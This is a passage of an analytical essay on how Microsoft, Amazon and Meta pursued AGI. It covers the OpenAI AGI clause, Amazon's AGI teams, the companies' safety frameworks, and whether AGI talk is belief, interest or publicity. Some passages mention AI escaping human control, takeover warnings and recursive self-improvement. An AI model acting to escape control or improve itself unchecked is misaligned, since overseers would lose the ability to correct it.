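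Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain competed to build programs that played games. He calls this a mistake in a passage reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2024). The laboratories had used the computing systems they built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He then compared Microsoft with Google and became "very, very worried". Microsoft, he wrote, was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of machine learning scale" (Fortune, 2024). Nadella forwarded Scott's email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, commenting that it was "why I want us to do this", according to Hypebeast's *Microsoft CTO Was “Very Worried” About Google’s AI Progress*. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI followed in July.

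In the passages that became public, Scott was impressed by "the scale of their ambition" at the other laboratories and by how that ambition shaped their data centres, chips and software, but he did not predict AGI. AGI advocates at OpenAI and DeepMind thus influenced Microsoft by building things it needed and didn't have, without persuading anyone there to share their beliefs about AGI.

### The AGI clause

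The investment had an unusual condition: OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, with no rights to AGI itself. The condition was meant to keep a single company from controlling AGI, and it made a great deal of money depend on a word that nobody had defined precisely. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through OpenAI's public statements. The terms changed as follows.

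- **July 2019.** OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI as its Charter defined it. Microsoft's licence would not cover such a system.
- **2023.** A confidential agreement added a test based on money. OpenAI would have reached AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Information reported this in December 2024.
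- **October 2025.** If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. It would lose its exclusive rights once the panel confirmed AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods then or in 2030, whichever came first.
- **April 27, 2026.** The companies dropped the clause. Microsoft kept a licence until 2032, but it was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

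The profit test is an absurd definition of intelligence, since a system that made $100 billion from advertising would pass and one that cured cancer and gave the cure away would fail. It is quite sensible as a contract term, though, because lawyers can argue about profits more easily than about intelligence. Microsoft also could not lose its licence under the test until OpenAI was able to pay its early investors everything it owed them. The test still left room for dispute, because someone would have to judge whether a system could earn that much before it had done so.

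Wired reported in June 2025 that both tests were in force. OpenAI's board could declare AGI under the Charter's definition by itself, but it needed Microsoft's agreement to declare it under the profit test. OpenAI therefore stood to gain financially from an early declaration, and Microsoft from a late one. The New York Times had reported in October 2024 that some OpenAI executives saw the clause as a way to get a better contract, though it was not written for that purpose.

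The clause may also have discouraged OpenAI from publishing research that would clarify what AGI means. According to Wired, OpenAI held back an internal paper that sorted AI systems into levels of general ability, partly because a published scale could have made it harder to declare AGI later. OpenAI denied that its relationship with Microsoft was the reason.

The panel would have removed some of the conflict of interest, although the companies never announced who would sit on it. They had also made the panel less important by letting Microsoft keep the models after AGI. Six months later they dropped the clause without announcing any discovery about AGI. The new terms also let OpenAI sell its services through any cloud provider, and Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. According to The Decoder, both companies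 told customers that the new terms were clearer and more predictable.

Greg Brockman welcomed the world to "the AGI era" a little over four months after that. By September, his saying so didn't affect anyone's licence. If he had formally declared his personal opinion in March, a panel would have had to examine the declaration, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would have depended on the panel's conclusion.

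### Nadella's growth test and Suleyman's limits

Nadella has never shown much interest in the moment when AGI arrives. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called companies' claims to have reached an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His preferred benchmark is the world economy growing at 10 per cent a year, a rate at which it would double in a little over seven years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

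This is a much stricter test than the one in OpenAI's Charter, since a system could outperform people at most work for years before enough businesses had reorganised to use it. The view also suited Nadella while Microsoft could still lose its licence if AGI was declared. But he may well believe it. Many economists would choose a similar measure, and Microsoft earns money when customers use AI, whether or not it is called AGI.

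Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI in March 2024. The October 2025 contract allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI. Nine days after the companies announced the contract, Suleyman introduced a superintelligence team. He called its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that works for people, stays within set limits and concentrates on particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or finding cleaner energy. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI. In December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control.

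A system that beats every doctor at diagnosis and does little else has more in common with DeepMind's AlphaFold than with superintelligence in the usual sense. Suleyman kept the exciting term "superintelligence" but removed most of the generality, which is the source of much of the danger. A diagnostic system doesn't need to browse the internet or copy itself to another computer, so its developers can forbid both without making it less useful.

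The plan's weakness is that Microsoft's customers also want general systems, and Microsoft sells them OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Limits on its own models therefore don't limit what it puts into offices. Herrera reports that Microsoft has aimed some of its models at specific uses such as transcription. That fits Suleyman's principle, but a company that can license the best general models from someone else would probably do the same without that principle.

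Nadella and Suleyman both dislike talk of a race to AGI, Nadella because he doubts that AGI is a meaningful milestone, and Suleyman because he thinks that what comes after it might be dangerous.

### Amazon's AGI teams

In summer 2023 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff in an email that Rohit Prasad, who had led the voice assistant Alexa, would run a central team to build "our most ambitious LLMs" (large language models). The passage quoted in *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023) does not mention AGI. The team became Amazon's AGI organisation. A former senior employee told Wayt, in *How Amazon Built a Key AI Team*, that Prasad brought around 8,000 of the 10,000 people who had worked under him at Alexa. Fortune (2025) describes the team's creation as part of a scramble after ChatGPT to build a competitive model and revive Alexa.

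Prasad did talk like an AGI advocate. He told Semafor (*Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?*) that he had worked on AGI for a long time, and defined it as AI that can do any task you want. Chow (2024) reported that AGI was the organisation's "north star". Vishal Sharma, a vice-president at Amazon, expected AGI to come gradually and lead to an "age of abundance", according to AI Business' *Amazon's VP of AGI* (2024).

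The team's assignments were more ordinary. Amazon's recruitment page features an engineer who moved from working on the company's home robot and was attracted by what the team could add to Amazon's devices and services. In June 2024 Amazon hired David Luan and much of his team from Adept, a start-up that built AI agents. In a memo to staff published by GeekWire, Prasad promised "practical AI solutions" for customers.

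That December, Luan opened a separate AGI laboratory in San Francisco. In *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco focused on long-term research*, Luan and Abbeel described its task as "enabling useful AI agents" that could act in the digital and physical worlds. They planned to organise it as an AGI laboratory might, hiring only a few dozen people, giving each as much computing power as possible and letting them pursue risky research. Its best-known product was Nova Act. Khandelwal (2026), in *Agents, codebases, and teams*, describes how it lets developers automate work in a web browser, such as filling in forms, making bookings and testing software. Amazon's customers could use Nova Act without having any opinion about AGI, though someone who believed in AGI could see the browser as a place to train general agents.

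In December 2025, Jassy moved "the team we've called 'AGI'" into a new organisation with chip design and quantum computing, under Peter DeSantis, who had spent 27 years at Amazon and built much of its cloud business. In announcing the change, Amazon stressed the advantages of designing models, chips and cloud services together. Prasad left at the end of that year and Luan in February 2026, according to PCWPlus' *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*.

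In July 2026 Amazon closed the San Francisco laboratory and cut an undisclosed number of jobs in the AGI organisation. A spokesperson told Millward (2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*) that the company was focusing on what mattered most to customers. Days later Constantin (2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*) reported that Amazon had stopped developing most of its Nova models, including its most capable one and its image and video generators, though it still supported existing customers. One of the models it stopped developing, Nova Omni, had been a highlight of Amazon's annual conference less than a year before (李, *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*). Amazon moved the engineers and computing power to a team called Frontier Model Research, led by Pieter Abbeel, to build one competitive flagship model.

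Amazon therefore did change its priorities but, oddly, only as it was dropping the AGI name. While it had an organisation named after AGI, it spread its effort over many products. It then concentrated its people and chips on a single frontier model, as OpenAI had done years earlier.

The team's model, Ergo, came out in December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, or learned numbers, and Amazon designed it for software engineering and long tasks. Customers can download and modify it, and Amazon hopes to attract those who want an open model that isn't Chinese. Amazon is competing on price, and it says Ergo is twice as fast as comparable models. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester told Herrera that Ergo keeps Amazon competitive but "doesn't leapfrog anyone".

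Amazon can gain from other people's belief in AGI without sharing it or organising itself around it. For most of the ChatGPT era, its main part in AI has been to run data centres for companies such as Anthropic. If Anthropic builds AGI, it will do so on computers rented from Amazon, which forecast $220 billion of capital spending for 2026.

### Triggers and safety rules

The table puts the main changes in order. "None known" means that the company announced no new safety rule as part of the change.

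| Change | Main trigger | New safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft invests in OpenAI, July 2019 | Google's lead in training large models | Licence excludes AGI |
| Amazon forms its AGI team, summer 2023 | ChatGPT | None known |
| Meta adopts the AGI goal, January 2024 | Product plans and competition for researchers | None known |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, June 2025 | Llama 4's poor reception | None known |
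| Microsoft's superintelligence team, November 2025 | New contract with OpenAI | Promise to keep its AI within limits |
| Meta's first closed model from the new division, April 2026 | Spending on a new start, and stated safety concerns | Broader safety framework |
| Amazon closes its AGI laboratory, July 2026 | Models that had not caught up with rivals' | None known |

New leaders mattered less than they might seem to. Zuckerberg hired Wang after Llama 4 disappointed him, and Jassy promoted DeSantis when Amazon's models were already trailing. Both chief executives decided on a change and then found someone to carry it out. Suleyman had been at Microsoft for 20 months before the contract let him start his team.

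At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. All three did so in February 2025. The deadline explains the timing much better than the companies' beliefs about AGI do.

Meta had the boldest goal of the three companies, but its safety framework was narrower than Microsoft's or Amazon's. Microsoft's covered advanced autonomy and Amazon's covered the automation of AI research, both especially important to people who worry about losing control of AI. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, though it promised to stop development if a model reached the "critical" level and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark, more than two years after it began trying to build AGI.

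## Whether AGI talk is belief, interest or publicity

The gap between Meta's AGI goal and its safety rules raises the question of whether AI companies mean what they say about AGI.

Leaders and staff at AI companies may believe that AGI is coming and could be dangerous, and may be acting on that belief.

A less flattering account is that commercial and career interests select for belief in AGI, without anyone having to lie. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to apply to OpenAI, investors are more likely to fund founders who sound sure of it, and someone whose savings are in the company's shares has little reason to look for counterarguments.

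The most cynical account is that companies talk about AGI, including its dangers, as publicity to impress investors, recruits and regulators, and would say the same things even if they privately thought AGI was nonsense.

| Account | Private messages | Costly choices | When incentives reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Match public statements | Companies give up money or time, even when nobody is watching | Statements change only if the evidence does |
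| Interest | Match public statements | Rare, because people find sincere reasons to avoid them | Statements drift towards whatever now pays |
| Publicity | More doubtful than public statements | Cheap, or well advertised | Statements change quickly and differ between audiences |

Private messages can be evidence that AGI talk isn't publicity, but they can't show whether people hold the belief on its merits or because it serves their interests, since they mean what they say in either case. Telling the two apart requires seeing what people say once a different belief would serve their interests better.

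### What the record shows

OpenAI's founders wrote about AGI to each other much as they did in public, although some of those emails went to a donor. The Anthropic and OpenAI employees who spoke anonymously to Axios for its November 24, 2026 report on unreleased models sounded more alarmed than their companies did in public. If the warnings were only publicity, the companies should have sounded more alarmed than their employees. At least one chief executive thought such warnings were bad for business. Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook were doing harm.

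The delayed training runs of 2026 are the best example of companies making a costly choice, though Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay. Individuals have made clearer sacrifices. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticise OpenAI.

Sam Altman's public statements have changed along with his incentives. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction. By then OpenAI had products to sell and was opposing SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. In September 2026 he agreed that the industry must pace itself. Self-interest explains the 2024 essay well, but both changes could also reflect sincere belief if well-behaved chatbots had reassured him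 and the Hugging Face break-in later alarmed him.

The California bill tested whether the companies would support regulation of the dangers they warned about. It would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition is what we would expect if its warnings were publicity, but OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead, which a company that believed its own warnings might also prefer.

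Sceptics have interests as well. Yann LeCun doubted language models while he worked for a company that was building them, and he now runs a start-up whose value depends on that doubt. He probably believes it, since he held the view before he stood to profit from it.

Some observations fit all three accounts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that AI could kill all humans, many people took his post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing before the company's listing. Readers can't tell from the post which it was. Anthropic also warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage. This doesn't show which account is right either, since the same ability could be both dangerous and profitable.

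Evidence separates two explanations only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frightening post before a stock market listing is 80 per cent likely if the author believes it and 70 per cent likely if it is publicity. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should then put belief at about 53 per cent. Now suppose a company is found to have secretly given up a profitable model years ago because it was dangerous. If that is 20 per cent likely under belief and 1 per cent under publicity, the same person, starting again from even odds, should put belief at about 95 per cent.

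### How promises attract money and people

The sociology of expectations studies the effects of promises about a technology before anyone knows whether they are true. Its basic idea is that a promise attracts the investment, staff and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true (e.g. Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*). The prospect of AGI, for example, helped OpenAI raise money to buy chips. The chips produced better models, which made the prospect look reasonable to the next investor.

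Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied transplanting animal organs into people, a field that had promised a great deal and then disappointed. They interviewed researchers, surgeons and policymakers, held focus groups with the public, and read documents going back two decades. People close to the research tended to be the most uncertain about it in private, but the same scientists could make forceful promises in public when they needed investors. Brown and Michael didn't think this was necessarily a contradiction, because a scientist can be a researcher in one setting and an entrepreneur in another. They also noted that entrepreneurs profit as soon as a promise raises the share price, while investors and patients usually bear the loss if it fails.

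This suggests that one person can be both sincere and promotional, depending on the audience. But the evidence comes from a small study of one medical technology, and the study relied partly on people's memories of their earlier hopes, which hindsight can distort. AI also fits the pattern only in part. Researchers at AI companies tend to be more confident than outsiders that AI will become very capable. They are less sure that anyone can control it, and in that respect they sound more like the transplant researchers.

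### Two chief executives' essays

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They used the term for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through science and technology. Such a vision can make one future seem natural and others hard to imagine.

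In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Emilio Barkett applies the idea to two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both, although Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long and sounds like prophecy, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and sounds like science.

- Self-exemption: the writer disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei explains that he usually avoids discussing AI's benefits because he might sound like a propagandist, then predicts doubled lifespans and cures for most cancers.
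- Teleological naturalisation: AGI appears as the next stage of history, when in fact particular companies and investors chose to pursue it. Altman sums up decades of disputed research in three words, "deep learning worked".
- Qualified acknowledgement: the writer admits a risk and immediately explains why things will turn out well. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
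- Implicit indispensability: the company seems necessary to the future, although the essay never presents it as a business. Neither man discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company.

Barkett does not accuse Amodei of bad faith. He thinks that leaders in this position are drawn to the same rhetoric whatever their personalities. He accepts that the essays may also reassure investors and regulators, but he finds that explanation incomplete, because the essays help to create the role of steward of humanity's future and the interests that come with it. This is close to the interest account, except that the interests don't come before the rhetoric.

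The study shows how the essays work as texts, but it covers only two of them, and Barkett acknowledges that he did not measure how readers respond. He also had no comparison group, so professors and charity directors may make the same moves when they write about the future. The essays' similarity is less surprising than he suggests, because Amodei had been the research chief at Altman's company. The leaders' writing has also changed since the study. In his 2026 essays, Amodei treats the speed of AI as something governments can choose, which is hard to reconcile with a story of inevitability, though Anthropic is still central to those essays.

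### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and undefined that hardly anyone can check them now. Ordinary hype, by contrast, ends when the product arrives and disappoints people. Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promises. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

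In September 2024 Altman said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which is soon enough to seem urgent but too far off for anyone to prove him wrong soon. The profit test in Microsoft's AGI clause is an example of uncertainty about AGI's value rather than its timing.

Belsunces Gonçalves presents the paper as theoretical and gives no rule for choosing the statements by AGI leaders that he draws on, so readers can't tell how typical they are. The idea of deep hype is also hard to test, because it covers both near and distant dates, and both hopes and fears. It suits vague promises about benefiting humanity better than forecasts with deadlines, which can be checked. Ilya Sutskever's predictions for 2020 proved wrong, and anyone can check Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet by autumn 2027. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI "almost entirely speculative", which is a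 poor description now that AI proves famous theorems, even if people still disagree about whether such a system is AGI.

### What people inside the companies believe

Two journalists have done much of the reporting on what staff believe. Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, and later interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees for *Empire of AI*. The article describes how competition and the need for money wore away the company's early ideals, but her reporting also contains good evidence of belief. In 2023 she and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that Sutskever had set fire to a wooden effigy of an unaligned AI at a retreat for OpenAI's leaders. Outsiders were not supposed to see the ceremony, so publicity doesn't explain it. Hao's sources were willing to talk about a secretive company, so they probably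 included more critics than a random sample would have.

Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that she spoke off the record with researchers at frontier companies, some of them friends and others strangers, and asked each what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. Someone speaking off the record has little to gain from promoting AGI, so these answers count against publicity as the explanation. The researchers' reasons for carrying on were mixed, though, and included optimism, a sense that the technology was coming anyway, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass" if they did not get rich first. That fear involves both a belief about AGI and a career interest.

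*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison of companies with universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven current and four former researchers at frontier companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All the company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that these conversations were encouraged. Academics were more sceptical and said that raising the subject could make them look like cranks.

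The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. One was that company researchers had seen for themselves earlier doubts about AI proved wrong. Another was that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors. One company researcher thought academics had an incentive too, since they might lose funding by talking about AGI. The explanation based on experience would support belief and the others interest, but 25 interviews can't show how much each contributes. Only 14 per cent of the 182 people invited took part, and those who thought the subject was silly may well have declined. Ten of the participants came through personal networks or other participants' recommendations, and one author identified the themes alone.

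Worry about AI extends beyond people who own shares in AI companies. Fortune cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave AI a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a later survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts knew the least about AI safety concepts. This could mean that learning about the subject makes people worry, or that people who already worry read more about it.

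Neither survey measures what the staff of a particular company believe. The public list of signatories to the letter *Pacing the Frontier* gives a hint. At launch, it included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. 267 people signed anonymously, so signing could not have helped their reputations. But signatories choose themselves, and colleagues who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter. TechSpot (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" but people at Anthropic understood them well. If he is right, the belief account fits Anthropic better than OpenAI.

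Many of the people who worry most also know each other. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call them an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. They studied how the community spreads and sustains its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members carry these ideas with them as they move between companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this study to warn of a monoculture, in which people rely on trust and reputation instead of checking each other's claims.

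If twenty researchers formed their views on the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than twenty independent judgements. Their shared view could still be correct, since physicists also share training and journals without being wrong for that reason. The study explains how the belief spreads and lasts. It also makes it more plausible that AGI talk reflects sincere belief, because a community that has held these ideas since the early 2000s did not invent them to sell chatbots.

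A better survey would anonymously ask a random sample of a company's staff for probabilities and dates, then question the same people again after they had left or sold their shares. Longer timelines the second time would be evidence for financial interest, while unchanged answers would favour belief. No frontier company is known to have published such a survey.

### Present harms and the companies' authority

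In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling people that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. He thinks this distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, agrees that such stories win press coverage and impress investors, and considers the companies' environmental harm a greater threat. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of AGI also draws attention away from biased algorithms and lost jobs.

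Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a more careful version of the case. He accepts that the risks may be real and the people warning of them sincere, but argues that their warnings still help to sell AI, because investors want to hear that their money is buying the most powerful technology in history. Showing that a company profits from a warning therefore does not show that it is lying, though a sincere warning can still be wrong.

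The evidence that fear sells AI is thinner than these critics suggest. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The companies don't seem to be using the threat of extinction to sell to ordinary customers, and not all the biggest sellers have used it on investors. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Warnings may be more useful to a company such as Anthropic, which presents itself as the safe choice. Publicity therefore explains hopeful talk about AGI much better than it explains frightening talk.

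Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025, to test whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more to begin with. The experiments measured how members of the public reacted to short texts. Talk of extinction could still crowd out other problems in legislatures, which have limited time, and in charities, which have limited budgets.

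The critics have a stronger case about authority. If AGI is coming and only a few companies understand it, governments will naturally ask those companies what to do, whether or not the companies are sincere. Barkett recommends settings in which companies must openly present their interests as commercial, on equal terms with everyone else. Regulators could also get more of their information from outside evaluators and from former employees who have sold their shares.
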